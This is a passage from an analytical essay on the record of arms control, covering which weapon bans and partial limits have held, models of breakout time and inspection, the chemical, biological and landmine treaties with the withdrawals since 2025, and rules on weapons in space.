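| Total ban on use only | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional rule on use | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total ban on a capability | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Cap or partial limit on a capability | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Testing or deployment limit | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving aside the testing and deployment limits, 18 of 22 complete bans held, but only 1 of 10 partial rules did. Whether a rule restricted use or capability made little difference, as 9 of 16 use restrictions held and 10 of 16 capability restrictions did.

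The numbers are small, and some depend on how one groups the cases. The four conditional rules on use cover undefended cities, submarines, mines and incendiary weapons. Scharre and Lamberth rate the incendiary rule a mixed success in their appendix, but in their text they describe the rules on mines and incendiaries together as generally "a miserable failure". They also treat five American and Soviet or Russian nuclear agreements as a single success. If each counted separately, half of the caps would have held. The last of the five, New START, has since expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Australia Group, which limits exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, are among the total bans because Scharre and Lamberth list both as bans on proliferation. If they counted as partial limits instead, 16 of 20 total bans and 3 of 12 partial rules would have held.

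The more serious objection is still that the weapons differed in value. States are likely to accept a total ban on a weapon they can do without and only partial limits on one they value, so conditional rules would fail more often even if their design made no difference. The bans on use that held include those on poison and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, neither of which an army needs to win a war. The three that failed were total bans on the crossbow, explosives dropped from balloons, and gas. Armies hoped that each of these weapons, including gas in 1915, would give them an important advantage.

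The labels "total ban" and "partial limit" can be misleading, as two old firearms laws show. Japan's rulers effectively stopped gun production in 1607, and this total ban lasted about 250 years, but Japan had no dangerous neighbours and almost no internal wars. In 1523, Henry VIII of England imposed a partial limit, prohibiting anyone with an income below 100 pounds a year from owning a gun. He dropped it 20 years later because he was going to war with France.

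Ideally, we would compare the same weapon under both designs. Mines come closest, since they have been subject to a conditional rule in 1980, which failed, and a total ban in 1997, which Scharre and Lamberth rate as generally successful. But the United States, Russia and China did not join the later treaty, so the ban was never tested on some of the armies with the most use for mines.

Military value does not fully explain why conditional rules fail, however. British and German leaders wanted to spare their cities in 1940 and gained little from bombing cities. They valued the bomber because they needed it for targets the rules allowed. Valuable weapons stay in constant use during a war, often close to what the rules forbid, whereas a government can keep its poison gas in storage. Value may therefore undermine conditional rules partly by creating more opportunities for mistakes. Scharre and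 Lamberth's cases cannot show how much of the failure comes from mistakes and how much from temptation.

Limits on places have a better record. States have kept weapons off the moon and military activity out of Antarctica, although the same weapons remain legal elsewhere. The boundaries are clear, but armies also have little reason to fight in either place.

### Compliance in 48 wars

A larger body of evidence covers prisoners and civilians as well as weapons. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the dataset behind Morrow's study of 48 wars. Each case records how one state treated one enemy on one issue, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. The researchers scored how serious and frequent the violations were, how far the central authorities were responsible, and how clearly the acts broke the law. Morrow then combined seriousness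 and frequency into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high compliance, 21 percent low compliance and 6 percent none.

The results differ greatly by issue. The score in the table adds the compliance levels of both enemies, so it runs from 2 (both comply fully) to 8 (neither complies at all).

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Pairs without a violation | Average score |
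|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 77% | 2.49 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 38% | 3.29 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 25% | 3.39 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 24% | 3.56 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 3% | 4.18 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 3% | 4.24 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 7% | 4.64 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 2% | 5.09 |

After Morrow adjusts for other influences, such as the intensity of the war, conduct at sea moves just ahead of bombing and the rest of the order stays the same. Compliance is about one level lower on the worst issue than on the best, an effect as large as that of any other factor he examined.

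The ban on chemical and biological weapons, the only rule here against particular weapons, has by far the best compliance record, as Scharre and Lamberth's finding would predict. Morrow's coding exaggerates its lead, though. He left countries without aircraft out of the bombing category because they could not violate its rules, but he counted countries without gas as complying because he assumed they could have made some. Violations were also severe when both sides broke the ban. In those nine pairs, the average score was 5.89, worse than for any other issue on which both sides committed violations.

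Morrow explains the ranking by who can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it. A ship's captain can break the rules on sea warfare, a pilot can break the rules on bombing, and a local commander can break a ceasefire. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a prisoner. The more people who can break a rule on their own, the harder it is for the enemy to tell whether their government is trying to keep it. This explains why the rules on submarines and bombing rank in the middle, even though they collapsed in the World Wars.

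Morrow estimates that once one side has committed its first violation, the other has about a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days and a 95 percent chance within a month. The dates alone cannot prove that the second violation was a reprisal, but governments rarely seem to spend long finding out whether the first was a mistake. Precise legal drafting also makes little difference to the response. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, they responded about as strongly to legally doubtful violations as to clear ones.

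### Obedience and accidents

A conditional rule therefore has to meet two requirements. A commander must be able to obey it in combat without losing the ship or the battle, and the enemy must be able to tell a deliberate breach from an accident. The submarine rule failed the first requirement. The bombing rule failed both, because crews could not aim well enough to obey it and their misses looked like attacks on civilians.

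The formula for stable restraint in the discussion of gas left out accidents, but it is easy to add them. Let q be the chance each month that the enemy mistakes an accident for a violation and ends restraint. Even if both sides comply, the rule then survives to the next month only with probability 1−q. A government that gives next month the weight d should therefore give the benefits of continued restraint the lower weight d′ = d × (1−q), and cheating does not pay as long as

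G ≤ p × d′/(1−d′) × L

Cheating is more attractive when an accident is expected to end the rule soon anyway. As before, G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection and L the monthly loss once restraint ends. In the earlier example, with G and L both equal to 2 and d = 0.9, a detection chance of 0.11 was enough to deter cheating. If accidents end restraint with a chance of 10 percent a month, d′ falls to 0.81 and the detection chance must be about 0.23. At 30 percent it must be 0.59, and above about 44 percent even certain detection does not deter cheating.

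Overlooking doubtful incidents reduces q, but it also reduces p, because a deliberate violation can pass for an accident. Governments avoid this dilemma only if accidents and violations look different. The stray gas incidents in Poland in 1939 were easy to overlook because no more gas followed. Britain had no such reassurance after bombs fell on London, because German aircraft were already attacking targets nearby.

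Technology can make an old rule easier to obey. Wrage notes that a modern crew with guided weapons can hit one building, or even one window, and links this precision to better observance of the norms on bombing. Air forces with such weapons can now realistically be expected to spare a hospital next to a barracks. Precision can also make a mistake look deliberate. A bomb that hit a hospital in 1940 suggested poor aim, but a guided bomb that hits one today suggests that somebody chose the target. The attacker may have relied on an outdated map or a false report, but the victim cannot see that.

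## Bans on development and possession

A government complies with a ban on possession years before any combat, by giving up its stock of the weapon and the factories that made it. Pilots therefore don't have to judge during a raid whether the ban permits a target. The difficulty arises in peacetime, when other governments need to know that the weapons are gone and that they would notice in time if production resumed.

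### Declaring, destroying, inspecting

Each member usually begins by declaring its stocks, where it keeps them and which plants produced them. Inspectors can compare this list with what they find, and any undeclared weapon is a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with it. The member then destroys the declared weapons, ideally in front of inspectors who make sure that nobody diverts any. Inspectors keep visiting afterwards because a state that has made a weapon still has people who know how to make it.

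Since a ban cannot remove that knowledge, its safety depends on time. Let B be the breakout time, from the first forbidden step to a usable arsenal. Let D be the time from that first step until other governments detect it, and R the time they then need for an effective response. The ban is safe as long as

B > D + R

Suppose a state that broke a ban would need 12 months to rebuild its arsenal, and its rivals would need 6 months to respond once they noticed. If they noticed after 3 months, they would be ready after 9, which is 3 months before the state finished rebuilding. If the state hid its work for 7 months, they would be ready after 13, a month too late.

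The breakout time depends on what the ban leaves behind. If a state needs s months to set up production, then makes v tons a month, wants an arsenal of A tons and has hidden H tons from the inspectors,

B = s + (A − H)/v

With a set-up time of 6 months, a goal of 600 tons and an output of 100 tons a month, B is 12 months, as in the example. Hiding 300 tons cuts B to 9 months, which uses up the whole margin. A state that has hidden nothing needs only 7 months if it can convert a civilian plant in one month. Destroying the stock is therefore not enough. Inspectors also have to watch factories that have never made a weapon, though they do not have to find every ton.

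The same figures can be used to work out how often inspectors need to visit. If breakout takes 12 months and a response takes 6, inspectors must detect a violation before the end of the sixth month. Suppose each visit has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, and the violator starts work just after a visit. Quarterly inspections provide one chance to detect the violation in time, at the end of month 3, so the violator succeeds half the time. Monthly inspections provide five chances, which reduces the violator's chance of success to about 3 percent. This calculation treats the visits as independent, so it overstates the chance of detection if the work is in a building the inspectors never enter.

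A state can respond to a violation with sanctions, protective equipment, an attack on the factory or a matching arsenal. Building a matching arsenal is usually too slow, because if both states need 12 months, the violator will finish first, having started earlier. A state that gives up a weapon therefore needs another way to respond to violations.

### From banning the use of gas to banning the gas

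The Geneva Protocol let states keep chemical weapons and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter their use. By the late 1980s, Iraq had shown that this did little to protect a weaker enemy. In March 1988, Iraqi forces also gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed thousands of people. The Protocol was a contract between states about their conduct in war, so it was poorly suited to restraining a government that gassed its own citizens. More countries were acquiring chemical weapons, while the superpowers, which each held tens of thousands of tons, saw less and less use for theirs.

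Inspection had long been the main obstacle to a wider ban on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up using chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once a treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never under any circumstances to develop, produce, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. They may not use gas against a non-member, against their own people or in reply to a gas attack, all of which the Geneva Protocol or its reservations had left open. Under the Protocol, a state committed no violation until it used gas. The Convention makes producing the gas a violation, so other governments may have months to react before anyone is hurt. Members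 cannot retaliate in kind, so they rely on inspectors, help with protective equipment and whatever punishment they can agree on.

### With inspectors and without

The Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors watch members destroy their declared stocks and production plants. They also visit civilian factories that handle chemicals on three lists. The first list contains agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. The third contains industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The ban also covers unlisted chemicals. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose, so a new nerve agent is illegal as soon as it is invented.

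Members declared more than 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

Inspectors have had much more trouble with what members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tons, but the OPCW kept finding gaps in its declaration, and its forces went on using gas. Russia reported in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stock. The following year, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The breakout condition does not protect against such attacks, because it concerns the time needed to build an arsenal, and an assassination requires only a small amount of nerve agent.

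Any member of the Convention may demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. No member demanded one in the Convention's first 25 years. A government that does so risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and perhaps a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

The Convention restricts use instead where a ban on possession would be impractical. Police forces may keep tear gas, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2024, the OPCW found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front line in Ukraine, and the United States accused Russia of using such agents against Ukrainian troops. Inspecting Russia's declared sites could not have prevented such use, because Russia may lawfully own the gas.

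Scharre and Lamberth argue that weapons a state can develop in secret may need a formal verification regime, while ordinary intelligence gathering can be enough for other weapons. The history of biological weapons supports this argument. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectorate. When it was negotiated, the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, armies expected little from them, and a quick treaty without inspections seemed better than waiting for an agreement on chemical weapons. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

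The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States could not prove its suspicions. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Detection had taken more than 15 years, which is longer than a state would need to rebuild a banned weapon.

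Inspectors might not have found the programme quickly either. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and a starter culture fits in a freezer. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. But without inspections, an honest member has no way to prove its honesty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their abandoned facilities in 1991.

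### Reporting and stigma

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also operate without inspectors, but they cover weapons that are harder to use unnoticed. A secret stock of anti-personnel mines is unlikely to win a war, and an army that lays them leaves evidence in the form of buried mines and injured people.

Governments negotiated the mine ban outside the CCW, where the need for consensus had produced only modest limits. In October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, gave other governments fourteen months to agree on a treaty and sign it in Ottawa, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. The ban has no exceptions because these countries went ahead without the states that would have insisted on them. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

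Members must destroy their stocks within four years, clear their minefields within ten, and report their progress every year. Campaigners check the reports against evidence from the field and publish the results in an annual survey, the *Landmine Monitor*. According to the 2026 edition, cited in Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia. For years, even the main countries that hadn't joined largely avoided using mines, although they had made no promise to do so. Stigma probably contributed, but they also held back because they fought few wars in which they badly wanted mines.

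| Treaty | How others check compliance | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Binding declarations, routine and challenge inspections | 90 days' notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Annual information exchange without inspections, complaints to the Security Council | Three months' notice |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) and Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Annual reports, questions from other members, campaigners' research | Six months' notice, but not during an armed conflict |

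### The withdrawals since 2025

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It argued that Russia had made the region more dangerous and that its own army needed every available means of defence. In the same month, ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed in April. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that all five gave formal notice between late June and late August 2025 and cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had taken effect by the end of December, Finland's by January 2026, and Poland's on 20 February.

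The treaty still has 162 members. The five countries that left all border Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed, so the threat alone does not determine whether a country leaves. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret" at the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

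Three of the states leaving the mine ban, Finland, Lithuania and Poland, have announced plans to make mines again. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of them. The situation with cluster munitions is less clear. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, describes threats of new procurement and proliferation during the year.

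Ukraine is in a different position because it was already at war, and the mine ban, which it joined in the 2000s, does not release a member that is fighting. In July 2025, Ukraine therefore told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation. They replied in December that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so in their view Ukraine is still bound. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls the attempt unlawful. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the American Quaker lobbying group FCNL, lists Ukraine among the governments that have recently used anti-personnel mines. Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions ban, and both Ukraine and Russia have used those weapons in the war.

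The Ukrainian foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The legal texts support the other members of the Mine Ban Treaty, but they have no plausible way to make Ukraine comply, and few of its allies want to try. The mines mostly harm civilians, and almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory may now be contaminated. Worldwide, mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84 percent of them were civilians.

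### American mine policy

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with each recent president. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* records that in January 2020 the first Trump administration let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere in the world. President Biden reversed this in 2022. According to Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*, his policy committed the United States not to develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines and, with some exceptions, not to export them. In November 2024, Biden nevertheless approved a shipment of mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later a second one, although Ukraine's treaty obligations forbade it to accept them. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed something to slow the Russian advance.

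On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden policy in a memo from what the administration calls the Department of War (2025). The memo's interim rules set no geographic limits on mine use. Regional commanders may authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and tell the secretary afterwards. The services may scrap only mines that are unsafe or do not work, and planners should assume that mines will be available.

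The memo keeps a restriction on design. American forces may use, make or buy only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid and have a back-up feature that disables them if self-destruction fails. The United States thus has a capability restriction on long-lasting mines but no ban on anti-personnel mines as such, and it can change the restriction with another memo.

The interim rules apply until Hegseth signs a permanent policy, which officials were due to recommend within 90 days. In April 2026, after that deadline, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked what the current policy was. The letter followed photographs of American mines scattered in a residential area near Shiraz, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified them as anti-tank mines dropped from aircraft,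 apparently the first American use of landmines in more than two decades. The 1997 treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, but Human Rights Watch also asked whether American forces had dropped anti-personnel mines with them.

The United States has not given up cluster munitions. In 2008, it announced that it would phase out types that leave too many unexploded bomblets, with full effect from 2019. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) notes that the first Trump administration postponed the change indefinitely in 2017.

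### What a possession ban prevents

A government that has destroyed its stock of a weapon cannot turn to it immediately when a war goes badly. Germany was able to release gas at Ypres in 1915 because it already had the cylinders and did not have to manufacture them first. Even a state that openly leaves a ban needs time to acquire the weapon again.

Finland is a good example because its plans are public. It gave notice of withdrawal in July 2025, but it had destroyed its old mines after joining the treaty in 2012 and no longer has a production line. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), a Finnish news report, says the army wants to buy a million mines for about 100 million euros and hopes production will start in 2028. In October 2026, the army was still finding out which companies were interested. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control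 Push*, expects contracts by late 2027. Finland has half a dozen capable manufacturers, but it will thus need at least two and a half years to resume production of a simple weapon that it had made since the 1960s.

The mine treaty's trade ban accounts for part of the delay. Demokraatti reports that Finland has few potential foreign suppliers because most of its partners still belong to the treaty. The treaty binds both producers and buyers, unlike the export ban on gas that delegates rejected in 1925.

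Finland is also working at a peacetime pace, so its schedule is weak evidence of how fast it could move in an emergency. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, told the news agency STT, in an article published by Demokraatti, that Ukraine produces its own mines. A state planning to break the ban in secret would also prepare as much as it could before doing anything outsiders might notice.

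When armies give up their stock of a weapon, they also lose the skills and habits of using it. If nobody trains with the weapon, officers stop building their plans around it, and a leader who wants it in a crisis has no unit ready to use it. The American memo has the opposite effect. Once planners count on mines to hold a flank, giving them up would leave a gap in the defence, which the next policy review will have to take into account.

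### What a possession ban costs

Inspections can expose secrets unrelated to the ban. To limit this, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for *managed access*, which allows the host of a challenge inspection to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors enter. Inspectors can still find evidence in a chemical plant, where a sample from a pipe can reveal a nerve agent without exposing other business secrets. Protecting secrets without hiding evidence can be harder in a biological laboratory, where both may be in the same freezer.

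A more serious drawback is that a party that complies with the ban has no stockpile to retaliate in kind if another party cheats, so it must build the weapons from scratch or respond in another way. The major powers could accept this for gas because they had masks, strong conventional forces and in some cases nuclear weapons. A small country next to a large army has fewer alternatives.

Whether this justifies leaving the mine ban depends on how much anti-personnel mines add to a defence. The treaty covers only mines that their victims set off, so members could always use anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier detonates by hand. Some delegations in Geneva argued that no military benefit could outweigh the harm to civilians. The Finnish army has drawn a different lesson from Ukraine, and Mikkonen said Ukrainian information about the effects of mines was one reason for leaving.

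The rule against leaving during a war may have made the problem worse. It is meant to hold members to the ban when they are most tempted to break it. But a government that thinks it might need mines in a future war has to leave while it is still at peace, and the five on Russia's border did so. Without the rule, some of them might have stayed and waited to see whether war came. They would then have remained members in peacetime, but an invasion could have led them to leave.

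## Limits on testing and deployment

Testing and deployment limits have a good record, but several of them cover places where armies have little reason to be, such as the seabed. Armies that face each other across a border are less willing to accept such limits there, because each has planned to fight in that area.

### Structural and operational arms control

In the late 1980s, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were about to negotiate over their armies in central Europe. In *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region*, Davis (1988) divided the possible arms control measures into two kinds. *Structural arms control* changes the size and composition of forces, for example by scrapping tanks. *Operational arms control* limits what forces do and how ready they are to fight, for example by keeping tanks away from a border or restricting exercises.

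The two kinds differ greatly in breakout time. Darilek and Setear (1990) point out in *Arms Control Constraints for Conventional Forces in Europe* that a tank 100 kilometres behind the border can cross it within a few hours, whereas replacing a scrapped tank can take much longer than a few months. A tank division withdrawn behind the Urals can return in several weeks for a few million dollars, while rebuilding a disbanded one takes many months and costs billions.

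As with a ban on possession, breakout must take longer than detection and response combined, but an operational limit leaves much less time for both. If an attacker needs ten days to bring its divisions forward and the defender needs seven to man its positions, the defender must detect the movement within three days.

Operational limits help because they make preparations for an attack harder to explain away. Davis expected that an army massing for an attack would probably give itself away even without an agreement. But NATO's sixteen governments might then have argued for days about whether it was only an exercise, and a ban on large exercises near the border would have given them less to argue about. An attacker must either break the limit early, which warns the defender, or obey it until the last moment and attack with less preparation. Darilek and Setear put the gain at hours, days or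 possibly weeks of warning. That warning may not save a defender with too few troops.

Darilek and Setear propose three criteria for a good constraint. *Defensive asymmetry* means that it hampers an attacker more than a defender. *Clarity* means that other governments can easily recognise a violation and know what it implies. *Economy* means that it saves money. Limits on exercises may do this, but moving whole divisions to new bases does not. They think limits on training and movement could be clear and economical, but are unsure whether such limits would favour the defender.

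Davis shows how a limit that sounds fair can help the attacker. If both armies had pulled back from the border, NATO would have lost the prepared positions its defence depended on. In a race to return, the Warsaw Pact would have had shorter road and rail routes and a single command. Limits on readiness could also have hurt NATO, because its smaller army depended more on being ready.

Davis therefore concluded that negotiators should combine operational and structural measures. He estimated that each side needed roughly 25 to 35 divisions for an initial defence if their forces were about equal. Both could keep that many ready to fight and hold any surplus at low readiness until they disbanded it. Operational limits alone would have left the Pact's larger army intact while the Soviet Union enjoyed the political and economic benefits of better relations with the West.

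### Exercises in Europe

European governments have notified one another of large exercises since 1975, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for an invasion or uses one as cover for an attack. They began with a voluntary arrangement and tightened it in the Stockholm Document of 1986, which also let them demand inspections. Its successor, the Vienna Document, requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the host must also invite foreign observers. A country may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in three years.

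These numbers make the rules clear, but they also make it easier for governments to stay just below the thresholds. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, 300 short of the threshold for observers, and Western governments suspected that many more took part. The Vienna Document also waives the 42 days' notice for exercises that a government orders without warning its own troops. Russia ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as its forces were seizing Crimea.

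In February 2022, Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month. Ukraine was warned, but as Darilek and Setear wrote three decades earlier, constraints do not deter a determined attacker who expects to have the stronger force.

### A treaty against weapons in orbit

Governments have argued for decades about what limits to set in space. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but does not cover conventional ones. *Norms for Outer Space* (West and Azcárate Ortega, 2022) lists several ways to attack a satellite. A missile launched from Earth can hit it, another satellite can approach and ram it, a laser can blind its sensors, a transmitter can jam its signals, and hackers can corrupt its data.

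In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty, which they revised in 2014, that would ban placing any weapon in space and using force against objects there. Diplomats call this the capability approach because the ban depends on what an object is. The ban on placement is still a deployment limit, since states could build the same weapons and keep them on Earth.

Critics object that nobody can define a space weapon. Raju (2026) explains in *Space security governance* that a satellite with a robotic arm can remove debris or break another satellite. The draft treaty also has no verification system, one of the main complaints that Reitmann (2025) lists in *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS*. Inspectors could examine satellites before launch, but this would expose the secrets of spy satellites, and they could learn little about an owner's intentions from a robotic arm.

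The dispute is also about missile defence. *Contesting the heavens* (Bower and Lantis, 2023) traces how Russia and China sought the ban because they feared American interceptors in orbit, while the United States saw it as an attempt to constrain its missile defences. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that is to include such interceptors. He put its cost at $175 billion, while Raju cites independent estimates from $161 billion to $542 billion.

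The objections about definition and verification are weakest for these interceptors. The United States openly calls them weapons. Each one passes over a given launch site only briefly, so a shield would need a great many, which would be hard to hide. A ban on orbital missile defences alone would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on all space weapons, but it would require the United States to give up a programme it wants.

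### Rules on behaviour

Western governments have instead promoted norms of responsible behaviour. In December 2020, the UN General Assembly backed this approach by 164 votes to 12. Japan's disarmament ambassador, Ogasawara Ichiro, argued in 2023 that a satellite's behaviour is easier for other countries to observe than its capabilities, according to The Diplomat's *A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security*. Iran's representative Sayyadnejad (2026) objected that such norms are ambiguous and politically subjective, and cannot replace a binding treaty.

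Satellite manoeuvres give some support to both views. In March 2025, American officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" with five satellites. Raju replies that all five were Chinese and that the manoeuvres were no evidence of preparation for combat. Later that year, the United States steered a satellite close to a British one, and the two countries called it a success. Everyone could follow the movements, but they disagreed about their purpose. Unlike a rule against "threatening" approaches, a rule on minimum distance would avoid that argument.

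### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. American trackers counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris that day, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. Five months later, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of *direct-ascent* anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from Earth to their target. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against. According to the United States, 38 countries had made the pledge by 2024.

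A state cannot secretly destroy a satellite in a missile test. The missile and the satellite collide at several kilometres per second, and the fragments stay in orbit for weeks or decades, depending on their height. Other governments and private companies track the fragments by radar and telescope. Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* argues that a ban on these tests would be the easiest space rule to write into law, because it would not require defining a weapon first.

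But states that make the pledge can keep their missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) notes that almost any missile defence interceptor with enough reach can also attack satellites. A missile can climb to about half its maximum range. In the simplest model, with a flat Earth, constant gravity g and no air, a missile launched at speed v travels at most v²/g, when launched at 45 degrees, and rises v²/(2g) when launched straight up. An interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres can therefore reach a satellite 1,000 kilometres up. Satellites are also easier targets than warheads because they follow predictable paths and carry no decoys.

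A state can practise attacking satellites without creating debris by intercepting a missile below orbital speed or aiming at an empty point in space. In 1959, the United States fired a missile close to one of its own satellites to show that it could hit one. The pledge also permits jamming and *co-orbital* weapons, which attack from orbit. The 2014 version of the draft treaty defines force as damage to another state's space object, so it would have permitted Russia's test on its own satellite.

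| Activity | Russian and Chinese draft treaty | Test pledge | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping missiles on Earth that can reach satellites | Permitted | Permitted | Partly, because they resemble missile defences |
| Destroying one's own satellite with a missile in a test | Permitted | Banned | Yes, from the debris |
| Placing a weapon in orbit | Banned | Permitted | They see the satellite, but often not its purpose |
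| Jamming a satellite | Not expressly covered | Permitted | The owner notices, but may not know who did it |

### Does the pledge favour countries that have already tested?

The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites. Critics say the pledge not to test suits countries that already know their missiles work, and a simple model supports this criticism. Suppose engineers start with no knowledge of a weapon's reliability and treat every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n tests, all successful, the chance that the next shot works is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 50 percent with no tests, 67 percent after one and 90 percent after eight. A ninth success adds less than one percentage point, so a freeze on testing hurts a newcomer much more than a country with a long record.

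Past tests cannot fully explain US support for a halt to destructive anti-satellite tests, because Russia and China have also tested and still voted against it. The United States gains more than they do from limiting debris in orbit, since its forces depend most on satellites. It has not run a destructive test since 2008, and it can learn much of what it needs from missile defence trials.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that states should be willing to give up destructive anti-satellite tests because these tests have little military value. If that is true, a ban will do little to slow the weapon's development. The reduction in debris would still be worthwhile, including for countries that will never own an anti-satellite missile.

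### The space talks in 2026

Neither approach has made much progress. A UN working group covers both, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two sessions a year for the group from 2025 to 2028. In July 2026, some delegations called for a binding ban on destructive tests, while others thought this too narrow because it left out development, deployment and use. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026) reports that the second year of talks ended with few results.

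The American pledge is still only a promise. Congress went further in 1985, when it barred tests against objects in space as long as Moscow also refrained. The following year, President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. In July 2026, the United States listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the Lowy Institute notes that none mentioned the pledge. The United States (2025) had called proposals for a ban on placement "unverifiable, hypocritical".

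In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink became the first American public official to disclose that the United States has weapons in orbit, according to *Meink* (Smith, 2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Puts Its Orbital Weapons On The Record* describes the weapons as co-orbital, so the test pledge does not cover them. Meink did not say what they do or when they were launched. A month later, Russia again asked UN members for legal commitments not to place weapons in space, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. Under such commitments, states would now have to remove weapons that other governments may be unable to identify.

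In December, U.S. Admiral Samuel Paparo said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). The United States evidently noticed, but most countries lack the sensors to check such a claim. By contrast, other countries did not have to rely on the United States to confirm the debris from the 2021 anti-satellite test.

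### Visible and invisible tests of military AI

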